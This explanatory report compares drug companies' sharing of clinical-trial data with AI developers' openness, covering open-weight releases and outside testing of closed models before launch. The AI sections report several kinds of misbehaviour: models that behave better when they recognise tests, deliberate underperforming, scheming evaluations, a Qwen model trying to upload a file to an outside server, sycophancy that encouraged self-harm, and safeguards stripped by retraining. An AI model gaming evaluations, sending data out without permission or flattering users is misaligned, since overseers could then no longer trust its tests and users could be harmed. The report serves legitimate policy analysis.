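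The data that arrived were often incomplete. Companies had removed some of the information about side effects from 12 of the 70 datasets, either by deleting rare events or by making the terms that described them vaguer. This protects patients whose unusual illness might identify them, but it also removes some of the best material for finding rare harms. Twenty datasets came without a clinical study report. The team had requested more than five trials from each of five companies, and two of those companies supplied every trial with no key data missing, so the gaps in the other datasets were at least partly a matter of choice.

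Data from trials of older drugs are harder to obtain. Hopkins and colleagues cite another team that sought data from 108 trials of medicines for Alzheimer's disease and diabetes. The team obtained data from 26 of the 78 trials that companies had sponsored. For 40 of the other 52, the data were too old and no longer existed, or nobody could establish who owned them. The team got no data from the 30 trials that had public funding or no identifiable funder, so companies, despite their restrictions, were better sources than universities and public bodies.

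Companies also differ in how they treat trials they have not listed. By September 2022, researchers had asked CSDR's companies about 1,791 such trials. The companies agreed to 726 and turned down 1,034. GSK agreed to 216 of 303, while Eisai agreed to 6 of 67 and Astellas to 10 of 99. The requests differed, and some refusals must have had good grounds, but differences this large probably reflect company policy. GSK had built its reputation for openness on this system, which gave it more reason to agree.

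Privacy explains fewer refusals than the companies' public statements suggest. When researchers asked YODA about 207 unlisted Johnson & Johnson trials, the company could not provide 83, usually because the trial was too recent, fell outside the policy, or concerned a product without regulatory approval. None was withheld because the company could not anonymise the data. Consent is a bigger problem at Vivli, where companies often say that the terms patients agreed to, or a contract, forbid further sharing.

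Vivli's *Reasons for Denial*, which runs to April 2026, also includes a few refusals that should interest critics. Regeneron declined a request to reanalyse survival in two pivotal cancer trials, saying it fell outside the company's policy. Pfizer refused a reanalysis of a trial of its antifungal drug voriconazole, citing legal, contractual or consent reasons. The list gives only a title and a category for each request, so readers cannot tell whether the company was protecting its patients or its product. Few such refusals appear in the list, but requests for reanalysis are also rare.

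### The case for an archive that few people use

A defender of these archives could argue that usage is the wrong test, because one reanalysis that overturns a misleading paper might be worth more than hundreds of minor studies. Navar's team found only one published check of a main result up to 2015, and it contradicted the original, which gives this argument some support. That check was presumably the reanalysis of Study 329, which came so long after regulators' warnings that it did more to correct the scientific record than to change what doctors prescribed.

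Ross reports that later replications using YODA's data "have supported – not undermined" the original studies. Reanalyses of trials published in the *BMJ* and *PLoS Medicine* largely did the same. Kochhar and colleagues likewise wrote that companies' fears of rivals seeking an advantage, or of outsiders trying to disprove trial results, had been "unfounded". That is surprising, because the platform they were describing grew out of the system used for Study 329, but it may be fair for the period they examined, which began in 2014.

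Ordinary new research is a better defence of data sharing. The first users of Johnson & Johnson's data contributed to a World Health Organization review of the tuberculosis drug bedaquiline and to a study of deaths among people taking antipsychotics. Both projects addressed questions that matter to patients, and neither was designed to find fault with the company.

Sharing data could deter misreporting even if nobody ever logged in, because a company that expects outsiders to examine its data has a reason to report the trial honestly. If misreporting would earn a company $10 million and exposure would cost it $500 million, misreporting is profitable on average when the chance of exposure is below 2 percent. Navar counted 3,255 available trials and five projects that set out to check a main result. If each project checked one trial, the average trial had about a 1 in 650 chance of being checked,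 or 0.15 percent, over the platforms' first two or three years. That is too low to deter the company in this example.

Critics, however, go after famous drugs and suspicious results, where the chance of a check may be far higher than average and exposure would harm the company most. Deterrence could therefore work for a bestseller but not for an obscure product. It is also much weaker if the company can keep an embarrassing trial out of the archive or reject a critic's statistical plan by itself.

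There is little direct evidence that sharing has made companies more honest. Johnson & Johnson now runs all its trials intending to share the data, according to Ross, whose project the company funds. This makes sharing easier, but it does not show that the company would otherwise have reported its results differently. The successful replications may mean that expecting scrutiny deterred companies from misreporting, but they are equally consistent with companies having reported these trials honestly all along, or having shared only their soundest trials. Deterrence cannot explain the results for trials that ended before 2013, because the companies reported them before they expected outsiders to examine the data.

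The best evidence that exposure changes behaviour is the better publication record that followed a different policy, the American reporting law of 2007. This suggests that a modest duty applied widely may deter more than a detailed archive that companies fill by choice. A fairer test of the archives would compare trials that companies knew in advance they would share with similar trials they knew they would not, and count how often the published outcome differed from the planned one in each group.

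Low use also puts a voluntary archive at risk. Medtronic withdrew its data after 18 months without a request, and trials have disappeared from CSDR when their sponsors left. Kochhar and colleagues warned that the cost of secure environments could make the model unsustainable if so few people used it. Doubts about a drug can take years to emerge. Avandia had been on sale for about eight years when Nissen and Wolski warned about it. If an archive closes for lack of use before such doubts arise, its data will not be available to investigate them. A company that knows it can close the archive also has less reason to worry about what it contains.

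## Whether openness improved drug companies' reputations

GSK hoped that openness would restore trust in the company. If it did, doctors might have believed GSK's trials more readily and prescribed more of its drugs. Patients might have been more willing to join its trials, investors might have paid more for its shares, and talented scientists might have preferred it to its rivals. Regulators might have asked fewer questions, but they had the least reason to change their minds because they already had access to the trial documents. Researchers have studied what doctors and the public think, mostly indirectly. No published study seems to have measured whether open companies recruit patients faster, hire better scientists or have an easier time with regulators.

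The timing makes any effect hard to isolate. GSK made its offer three months after its guilty plea, and Medtronic turned to Yale within weeks of an attack on its product. A company whose reputation is at its lowest point will probably recover somewhat whatever it does, and in a before-and-after comparison that recovery would look like an effect of openness. Comparing companies that shared their data with similar ones that did not would be better, but the industry's code on data sharing took effect in January 2014, eight months after GSK's system opened, which left few large companies for the comparison. People who judge the industry as a whole may also have given closed companies some of the credit. Over the next decade, drug prices, the opioid crisis and the Covid-19 vaccines could also have changed public opinion.

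### Polls and patient groups

In surveys, many people say that open data increases their trust. Pew Research Center found that 57 percent of American adults trust findings more if the researchers make their data public, while 34 percent say it makes no difference. But 58 percent trust findings less if industry paid for the research. In a 2019 American survey reported in *Signaling the trustworthiness of science*, 68 percent said it mattered whether scientists were open about their data and methods. In a survey about drug companies described by Clinical Leader (2026), half the respondents expected to trust the industry more if it shared more about its completed research. These people were predicting their own reactions, and people can easily endorse openness in a survey without trusting companies more when they practice it.

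Public trust does not seem to follow companies' record of disclosure. In a 2013 British survey cited in *A review of the key issues associated with the commercialization of biobanks*, 66 percent of respondents trusted university scientists completely or a great deal, but only 32 percent trusted industry scientists that much. Yet *Commitments by the biopharmaceutical industry to clinical trial transparency* found results for 74 percent of company trials, compared with 46 percent of those run by other institutions. The public may have good reason to be warier of companies, which profit from favourable results, but a company cannot expect much credit just for reporting more than universities do.

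Each year the research firm PatientView asks patient groups, which know the industry better than most people, to rate drug companies' reputation. According to STAT's *Pharma’s reputation among patient groups rose last year*, 57 percent of more than 2,400 groups rated the industry's reputation good or excellent for 2025, compared with 60 percent in 2022. Companies received far more requests for trial data in this period than a decade earlier, but the ratings did not visibly improve. PatientView also ranks individual companies, but nobody seems to have checked whether those that share more data rank higher.

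Some specialists publicly praise drug companies. Prescrire, an independent French drug bulletin, put GSK, Lilly, Roche, Takeda and Viatris on its honours list for 2025 for answering its questions regularly and quickly. Prescrire (2026) added that their answers were only partial, so a company could earn this award without full disclosure.

### Experiments on trust

To test how doctors react to company funding, Aaron Kesselheim and his colleagues gave 269 American internists summaries of trials of three invented drugs, and randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and who had paid for it. The doctors recognised the more rigorous trials, but they also had less confidence in company-funded trials and were less willing to prescribe the drugs tested in them, as NEJM Clinician reports. Neither this experiment nor, it seems, any other published one has tested whether doctors believe a company's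 trial more when outsiders can get its data.

Openness might be expected to improve companies' reputations somewhat. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) defends the doctors because a summary cannot reveal unpublished negative trials, switched outcomes or a weak comparison drug. Study reports and patient-level data would expose many of these tricks, though a busy doctor would need to hear that someone had checked them. The possible gain also depends on how much distrust already exists. In a similar experiment, described in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Dutch psychiatrists judged a trial of a fictitious antipsychotic about equally reliable whether or not they were told of industry funding.

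The closest test of whether open data offsets distrust of company money was done on the general public. Rosman, Bosnjak and colleagues, in *Open science and public trust in science*, first surveyed 504 Germans. Of these, 74 percent said they trusted findings more when the researchers published their data, according to ZBW's *Open Science and the trust of the public in science*. Another 588 people then read four fictional study summaries that differed in openness and in whether the funding was public or private. Openness raised trust, but less consistently than in the survey, and Rosman and colleagues found no evidence that it reduced the damage private funding did to trust. Doctors reading about drugs might react differently, but the result is discouraging for a company that hopes open data will make people overlook who paid for a trial.

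Other experiments on openness in science give mixed results:

- *Do Open-Science Badges Increase Trust in Scientists* (2022) found that badges for open practices increased trust among student teachers, social scientists and the public.
- An Austrian study of 276 people, presented at the SIPS (2025) psychology conference, tested whether openness would raise trust if people first read a short introduction to it. It did not.
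- *No harm in being self-corrective* describes an experiment in which people trusted psychology less after learning about proposed reforms, perhaps because they were surprised that psychologists did not already work that way.

A drug company that promises to publish all its trials risks hurting its reputation, because some people will learn from the promise that it had not been doing so.

Disclosure can also lower trust in people who have nothing to hide. Since the 2010s, American law has required companies to report their payments to doctors on a public website. *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians*, which used repeated surveys of 1,388 adults, linked the website to lower trust in respondents' own doctors, whether or not respondents knew of any payments. Stanford Medicine (2019) reported a 2.7 percent fall, although fewer than 5 percent of adults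 said they knew about their doctors' payments or had used the site. The study suggests that disclosure can change the opinions of people who never read what was disclosed. Sharing trial data need not have the same effect, because a trial record usually doesn't look bad in the way a payment does.

### Share prices

If investors expected openness to be profitable, a company's shares should rise when it announces a new policy. No published study seems to have measured this for data sharing, and the effect would be hard to detect. If a $100 billion company's share price typically moves by 1 percent a day for unrelated reasons, an announcement that added $200 million would move it by 0.2 percent, too little to distinguish from normal variation. Averaging over many companies that announced on different days would reduce this noise, but the industry associations announced their code for all their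 members at once. A price change would also combine any gain in reputation with the expected cost of lawsuits and lost secrets.

### The Good Pharma Scorecard

It is easier to observe whether companies want a reputation for openness than whether they have one. The Good Pharma Scorecard is an annual ranking run by Bioethics International, a non-profit founded by the Yale researcher Jennifer Miller. Miller, Ross and colleagues (2019), in *Sharing of clinical trial data and results reporting practices*, added a measure of data sharing to it and recorded how companies responded. The measure covers the mid- and late-stage trials behind a newly approved drug and has five equally weighted parts:

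- The company has registered the trials, so that researchers can find them.
- Its policy gives access to patient-level data that are ready to analyse, along with the study report or equivalent documents.
- The policy explains how to request the data.
- The company reports each year how many requests it received and whether it granted them.
- The policy promises the data within six months of the drug's approval or 18 months of the trial's end, whichever is later.

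The deadline closed a loophole. Some companies had promised data only after a journal published the trial, so they could withhold the data by never publishing.

Twelve of the 20 largest companies had a new drug approved in 2015. In February 2018 Miller and colleagues sent these companies the data behind their assessments, but not the rankings, and gave them 30 days to correct errors or improve their policies. In *Clinical trial transparency and data sharing among biopharmaceutical companies*, Axson, Mello and colleagues (2021) repeated the exercise with 42 companies, 25 of them outside the top 20.

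| | Drugs approved in 2015 | Drugs approved in 2016 and 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies assessed | 12 | 42 |
| Fully met the standard at first | 3 (25%) | 8 (19%) |
| Fully met it after the chance to improve | 4 (33%) | 11 (26%) |
| Median score at first | 63% | 60% |
| Median score afterwards | 80% | 69% |
| Companies that improved their policies | 3 | 4 |

In the first round, AstraZeneca agreed to report what happened to data requests, Novartis set a timetable for sharing, and Gilead substantially expanded its policy, though Miller and colleagues could not confirm that Gilead was responding to them. Miller and Amy Price write in *Data sharing in clinical trials* that almost half of the low-scoring companies improved. But there were nine low-scoring companies, so the share was a third even if Gilead is counted. Neither round had a comparison group of unassessed companies, and some of the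 changes might have happened anyway. Still, several companies changed their policies within weeks of receiving an assessment, which would be unlikely if none of them cared about it.

The changes were also easy to make, since most of them needed only a new commitment in a policy. Miller and colleagues did not check the quality of the data, how easily researchers could get them, or how companies judged requests. A company could reject most requests and still score 100 percent, as long as it reported the rejections. Roche, once reluctant to release its Tamiflu records, tied for first place in overall transparency with a perfect score. Two thirds of that score depended on whether companies had actually registered their trials and made the results public, so it is some evidence that Roche had changed. The remaining third, for data sharing, was based mainly on written policies and is weak evidence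 of how Roche treated researchers who asked for patient-level data. Joseph Ross, who co-wrote the scorecard, also helps lead the YODA Project and receives support through Yale from Johnson & Johnson, which got full marks for data sharing. The criteria are public, though, so others can check the result.

Large companies did much better than small ones. In the second round, their median data-sharing score was 100 percent, compared with 20 percent for the rest. Of the large companies, 94 percent took part in the checking and improvement stage, compared with only 21 percent of the others. Axson and colleagues suggest that smaller companies lack staff and regulatory experience. They probably also have less of a reputation to protect.

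### Why companies respond to rankings that few people read

Few patients are likely to have heard of the scorecard, but a ranking can put pressure on companies even if it has only a few influential readers. Miller and Price suggest that patient groups could refuse to help low-scoring companies recruit for trials until they improve, and that investors could make similar demands. It is unclear how many groups have acted on these proposals. Companies do act as if such ratings matter. GSK's *Responsibility reports* lists its current and previous scores in outside ratings, including two from firms that advise investors. When Johnson & Johnson topped the scorecard for a second year, its chief medical officer said the company was "honored", according to CenterWatch's *Good Pharma Scorecard judges clinical trial transparency*.

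A ranking also draws attention to companies without a data-sharing policy by listing them below named competitors. Otherwise, such a company can usually go unnoticed, much like Dye's manager with bad news. Ignoring the assessors doesn't prevent this exposure, because they work mainly from public records.

Low scores can also help employees who already want more openness, because a poor score and a list of what would raise it can strengthen their case to managers. In a survey of a professional body for doctors in the British drug industry, 81 percent of respondents said that sponsors had a moral duty to make trial data available (Clinical Leader, 2014). Only a quarter of members responded, and they may have been keener on openness than the rest.

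Miller and colleagues cite a study of 598 firms that received environmental ratings. Firms with poor ratings improved, especially in heavily regulated industries and where improvement cost little. Drug companies are heavily regulated, and some improvements cost them little, such as setting a deadline or reporting an annual count of requests. A ranking is much less likely to make a company release trial data that could lead to lawsuits.

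Companies may also find it useful to be seen cooperating. Goldacre, Lane and colleagues (2017), in *Pharmaceutical companies' policies on access to trial data, results, and methods*, audited 42 companies and found that their policies varied widely. EFPIA, the industry's European trade body, had objected to the AllTrials campaign four years earlier, but it welcomed the campaign's audit and cited companies' engagement with it as a sign of how seriously they took the issue (EFPIA, 2017).

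### GSK's study of its own publications

GSK has also used its records to answer critics. Evoniuk, Mansi and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of study outcome on submission and acceptance metrics*, asked whether the company favoured positive results when it submitted studies to journals. All four authors were current or former GSK employees. They examined 1,064 drug studies, nearly all completed between January 2009 and June 2014, when company policy required staff to submit every study within 18 months. An outside contractor and one of the authors classified each result without knowing whether GSK had published it.

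| Result for GSK's drug | Studies | Submitted to a journal | Published or accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 321 | 79% | 66% |
| Unfavourable | 155 | 92% | 77% |
| Mixed | 52 | 94% | 77% |
| No formal comparison | 536 | 85% | 71% |

GSK submitted unfavourable results more often than favourable ones, mainly because it had not submitted 49 routine studies that showed two formulations of a drug behaved alike, which counted as favourable. Without those studies, the submission rate for favourable results rises to about 93 percent, almost the same as for unfavourable ones. Research on other groups of studies had found a clear preference for favourable results. *Systematic Review of the Empirical Evidence of Study Publication Bias* reported publication rates ranging from 60 to 98 percent for positive trials and from 19 to 85 percent for negative ones.

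Only GSK could have done this study, and outsiders cannot easily check it, because they cannot see which papers a company submitted and journals rejected. In peer-review comments published by the BMJ, reviewers worried that the sample left out studies GSK had never submitted, and the company replied that it had included them. The sample did leave out vaccine studies and trials that stopped before enrolling enough patients for the main analysis.

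A more serious limit is that Evoniuk and colleagues did not check whether the published articles reported the right outcomes. Study 329 was too old to be included, but under their method it would have improved GSK's record by counting as an unfavourable result that the company had published, even though the article was misleading.

In GSK's *Setting the record straight*, its research chief, Patrick Vallance, said the analysis allowed the company to challenge the perception that drug companies "cherry-pick what is submitted for publication". *Tackling submission and publication bias* (Wonder, 2017) points to a letter in the *BMJ* disputing the claim that such bias is no longer a problem. Evoniuk and colleagues were more careful than Vallance, acknowledging that one company's record might not apply to others. Companies have more reason to publish such a study when they expect a good result,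 so GSK's figures reveal little about companies that have not published theirs.

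## AI companies that publish their model weights

A drug company that shares patient-level data keeps some control over who sees them and where, but an AI developer gives up that control when it publishes a model's weights. Anyone can download the model, run it on their own computers and publish what they find without telling the developer. Meta, OpenAI and several leading Chinese developers have published the weights of some of their models for commercial and political reasons, and outside scrutiny has mostly been a by-product.

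### What researchers can do with the weights

A team may suspect that a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Through an ordinary interface, the team can only compare the model's answers to prompts that do and don't look like tests. With the weights, it can also record the model's activations in both cases, look for a pattern that separates them, and suppress that pattern while the model runs. If the good behaviour disappears, the team has evidence that the pattern contributes to it, which the answers alone could not provide. The team can also retrain the model and see whether the behaviour survives.

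Some developers of closed models sell a limited form of retraining through their interfaces. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed review of the evidence, gives OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example. But according to *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026), closed models allow only "limited and noisy" evaluation. Access to the weights is enough to compare models and to answer many, but not all, questions about how they work.

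A downloaded model also stays the same, while companies change and retire the models they host. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, checked 74,029 papers on language processing published since 2018. Of the papers that used closed models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 71.6 percent relied on at least one version that the company had since marked for retirement, and 34.3 percent on one it had already shut down. In 1,348 papers, every closed model used had been shut down by June 2026, so nobody can rerun those experiments through an official interface. A team that kept a copy of an open-weight model could repeat its experiment years later.

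### How much research relies on open weights

Bucknall and Trager made an early count of how safety researchers got access to the models they studied. They collected 66 papers published between 2020 and April 2023 and sorted them by field.

| Field | Own organisation's model | Downloadable model | Interface only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment (making models follow people's wishes) | 11 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
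| Evaluation | 5 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Interpretability | 14 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Robustness | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 32 | 22 | 6 | 6 |

No alignment or interpretability paper in Bucknall and Trager's sample relied on an interface alone. The sample probably overstates the use of in-house models, because they started from the AI companies' own publications. Among the 18 papers by academics, ten used downloadable models and five used an interface.

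Downloadable models were often too weak to be useful at the time. One researcher told Bucknall and Trager that the large open models struggled when a prompt replaced words with variables such as x and y. There was therefore little point in studying how they handled such prompts.

Nobody seems to have repeated this count for recent safety papers, but broader evidence suggests heavy use. Dong and colleagues found that 53.6 percent of language-processing papers since 2023 used at least one open-weight model. Meta's models appeared in 15,126 papers and Alibaba's in 8,788, though most of these papers are not about safety. *Position* (2025) counts more than 60 peer-reviewed studies that used versions of Meta's Llama models to develop attacks, defences or interpretability tools. It argues that leading developers should have to publish small versions of their models, which is a reason to stress the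 benefits, but its claim of 60 studies is modest.

Researchers need no approval to start working with open weights, whereas applicants for trial data usually wait months. Vivli's 646 publications are a small fraction of the number of papers that used Meta's models. That comparison is skewed in AI's favor, because the field is much larger and many of its papers use a model as a tool without examining it. Researchers who use open weights must also pay for the computers, an expense that users of the trial archives mostly avoid. Half of the open-weight models in Dong and colleagues' count had 8 billion parameters (learned numbers) or fewer, while Meta's largest open Muse model has 816 billion.

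### Why companies give models away

Companies publish weights partly to win developers. A developer who builds on one of Alibaba's free Qwen models, for example, may later pay Alibaba to host it. Qwen models had more than 3 billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's, according to *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026), a report in a Chinese state newspaper. The figures come from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and they count downloads rather than users, since one program can download a model many times.

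Giving models away can also weaken rivals, because a good free model limits what they can charge for a similar one. Giving them away costs little to a company like Meta, which earns its money from advertising. *Position* notes that Meta reported no measurable loss of revenue from its own paid service. Companies seldom admit to this motive, so the main evidence for it is what they choose to publish.

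OpenAI, for example, gave away a model that could compete with other free models but was clearly weaker than the one it was about to sell. It published the weights of its gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025 (Hugging Face, *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!*, 2025) and launched the closed GPT-5 two days later. The research group Epoch AI scores the larger gpt-oss model at about 141 and GPT-5 at 150 on an index that combines many benchmarks.

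Publishing weights may also help companies recruit, since engineers often like their work to be visible, but there is little evidence of how much this matters.

National rivalry is easier to document. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, pressed for changes to American policy on open-weight AI when Meta released a small open model in August 2026 (Scott, 2026). *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily Online, 2026) presents open models as a national achievement. Governments can also discourage openness. Chinese authorities have talked with the country's top technology firms about restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, according to *OpenAI launching most advanced GPT model after delaying release* (2026).

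### What each company publishes in late 2026

| Developer | Recent open-weight model | Newest flagship |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Muse Spark Open (October 2026) | Muse Wonder, closed |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss (August 2025) | GPT-6 family, closed |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8 models (August 2026) | Qwen4-Max, closed |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, open |

Meta's Muse line of models is partly open. The company built its reputation for openness on Llama, whose weights it first released in 2023, but it kept the first Muse Spark closed in April 2026. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Meta would not say whether it would publish the weights of version 1.3. In October it unveiled Muse Wonder, its strongest model, and kept it closed. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026)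 reports that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, cited security and performance as the reasons.

Days later Meta published Muse Spark Open. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) thinks it is probably an older version, Muse Spark 1.2, with extra safety training. He ranks it as the strongest American open model but behind the best Chinese ones. The licence allows internal research, but companies that deploy the model and make more than $20 million a month need a separate agreement with Meta. Lambert says other developers use similar terms to get a share of the revenue when someone resells their models. These conditions suit a company that wants developers to use its model but does not want large rivals to profit from it.

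Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max closed in 2025. In August 2026 it promised to publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max within a week (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*), but in November it kept Qwen4-Max closed. OpenAI's recent launches, from late September to early November, were all products it hosts itself.

Scrutiny does not seem to drive these decisions. Meta's announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), mentions that open releases help safety research but mostly covers benchmarks, hardware and where to get the model. If Meta mainly wanted outsiders to find dangers, it would have more reason to open Muse Wonder, at least to trusted researchers.

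Open models still receive real scrutiny, which the developer cannot control. In October 2026 Cohere, a Canadian AI company, said that one of Alibaba's open Qwen models had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a contained test (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Drug companies had long feared adverse findings from competitors, but their contracts let them screen requests, a protection Alibaba lacked. Alibaba stressed safety when it launched Qwen4-Max three weeks later, but there is no evidence that Cohere's finding led it to keep that model closed, and it may simply have wanted to charge for its best product.

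### What published weights leave out

The best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, up from about three months in its October 2025 estimate. In cybersecurity the gap was six to seven months. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

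A lag of a few months may not matter for basic research, but it makes companies harder to hold to account. If researchers find a flaw in an open Qwen model, OpenAI can reply that GPT-6 doesn't share it, and the researchers cannot inspect GPT-6 to check. Open weights let researchers closely examine the models that companies give away, but the strongest models on sale remain much harder to examine.

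Companies also usually withhold the training data. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that this prevents outsiders from fully reproducing how a model was made. One researcher told Bucknall and Trager that without the data, it is also hard to know whether a model copied a worrying behaviour from its training text or developed it independently.

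Checkpoints would help researchers see when a behaviour first appeared, but most developers do not release them. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) names Pythia and OLMo 2, two families of models built for research, as options for studies that need checkpoints.

### The dispute over release

A company cannot take back weights it has published. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to the closed GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done that with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month. A developer that regrets a release can only keep its next model closed, whereas Medtronic could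 withdraw its Infuse data when requests stopped.

The main argument against release is that people can remove a downloaded model's safeguards by switching off any filters and retraining it to stop refusing harmful requests. Toh and Jain (2026) argue in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that a developer can test a model thoroughly before release and still know little about the altered versions. They would let only vetted organisations use the most capable systems. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data may make safeguards harder to undo. Casper and colleagues report some success with this, but also a failed attempt with gpt-oss.

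Cybersecurity makes the dispute more urgent. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.AI, could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update. Britain's AI Security Institute treats the gap between open and closed models as time for defenders to prepare. The institute put the gap at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

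Supporters of release reply that defenders need good models too. Hugging Face used an open GLM model to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, a critic named Papadatos calls this overstated, because a criminal gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Supporters also argue that safety depends on the whole system around a model, as *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on openness and AI safety, sets out. Hospitals and banks therefore have good reason to add their own protections, but someone who wants to do harm will leave them out.

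Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.AI helped to write, argue that the largest models need so much computing power that only well-resourced groups can easily misuse them. This protection may not last. Meta advertises that Muse Spark Open runs on two desktop computers, although retraining it would take more. Tse and colleagues still conclude that developers should set stricter limits for open models than for closed ones, because developers cannot step in after an open model is released.

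Toh and Jain report that in 2024 a US government agency found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, but recommended watching for new dangers. Models have become far more capable since then, so that judgment only weakly supports publishing today's strongest ones. The case for publishing small models is much stronger, because they are less dangerous and researchers do most of their open-weight work on them. But small models cannot fully replace the largest ones. In seven of Bucknall and Trager's twelve interviews, researchers mentioned abilities that appear only in larger models.

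## Testing of closed AI models by outsiders before release

Outsiders cannot download Claude or GPT-6, so they can examine these models only on terms the developer sets. Up to mid-2026, the leading developers of closed models offered some mix of free access for researchers, short tests before release, and confidential information for a few trusted evaluators. An independent panel often reviews requests for clinical-trial data, but AI developers chose who got access, what they saw and, in some cases, what they could publish.

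### Credits, invitations and contracts

Credits are the most modest offer. Developers charge by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word, and credits let a researcher run a model many times without paying. They make black-box research cheaper but reveal nothing more about the model. METR, an American non-profit that tests how well AI models can work on their own, uses access and tokens from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI but accepts no payment, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

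OpenAI offers all its outside assessors money or credits and promises, in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), that payment never depends on the result. That rules out paying for a favorable result, but an assessor who hopes to be invited back still has some reason to be lenient, as does a bond rating agency that wants to keep an issuer's business.

OpenAI has invited outsiders to test its models since it launched GPT-4 in 2023. The teams that tested GPT-5 received early checkpoints. Some also received versions with fewer safeguards, or the model's unedited reasoning text, which can reveal that a model is deliberately underperforming. For its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI asked assessors to review its methods instead of running their own tests, because few outsiders had the equipment to retrain a large model to see how harmful it could become. OpenAI changed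 its procedure in response to some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting the rest.

In return, assessors sign confidentiality agreements. The contract excerpts that OpenAI has published require written approval before an assessor publishes any research from the work. The contract terms, the assessor's own work, and everything an unreleased model produces are all confidential. Some of these limits end when the model launches, but developers do not launch the versions without safeguards, so findings about those versions may stay secret for longer. Formally, OpenAI has a veto over the publication of findings, which drug companies do not have on Vivli, although OpenAI describes its review as a check on confidentiality and accuracy.

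Evaluators also impose some secrecy. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sets out six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename.

### How long evaluators had

The table shows how long some pre-release tests lasted. It draws on a list in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. The blogger miclchen compiled the list with an AI model's help and spot-checked the entries. It covers only tests with published lengths, so these tests may not be typical.

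| Model | Launched | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Under a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
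| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |

The EU's code of practice for AI developers treats 20 business days as appropriate for most such tests. The test of GPT-5 came closest. METR received its first checkpoint four weeks before the launch but spent only three weeks on the evaluation. The table shows no trend towards longer tests.

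A short testing period can keep outside testers from reaching a conclusion, as happened with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research specialises in testing for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, Apollo received an early checkpoint on 24 January and another on 26 January. Anthropic launched the model on 5 February. Apollo's preliminary tests found no egregious misbehaviour, but the model often remarked that it was being tested, so its good behaviour was weak evidence of alignment. Apollo expected better experiments to take significant time and decided to give no formal assessment. In a statement that Anthropic printed, Apollo said the testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

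Apollo therefore neither cleared nor failed the model. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing this, because if it had left Apollo out, readers could not have told whether a test was inconclusive or never took place. But Anthropic released the model without the answer Apollo had been looking for.

The UK institute faced the same difficulty in its three days. It found no case of Opus 4.6 sabotaging AI safety research. The model mentioned being tested in 2.3 percent of interactions, compared with about 11 percent for two earlier Claude models. Yet when the institute showed it a real conversation and a test, it picked out the test 80 percent of the time, more often than either predecessor. The institute warned that the model might behave differently outside a test.

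Anthropic's own staff went further by suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested and rerunning behavioural tests, much as a team could with an open-weight model. An evaluator who sees only outputs and reasoning text cannot do this.

### Three levels of access

Evaluators and developers have lacked a shared way to describe differences in access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels, each combining access to the model, information about it, and time to evaluate it. Each level includes everything in the one before.

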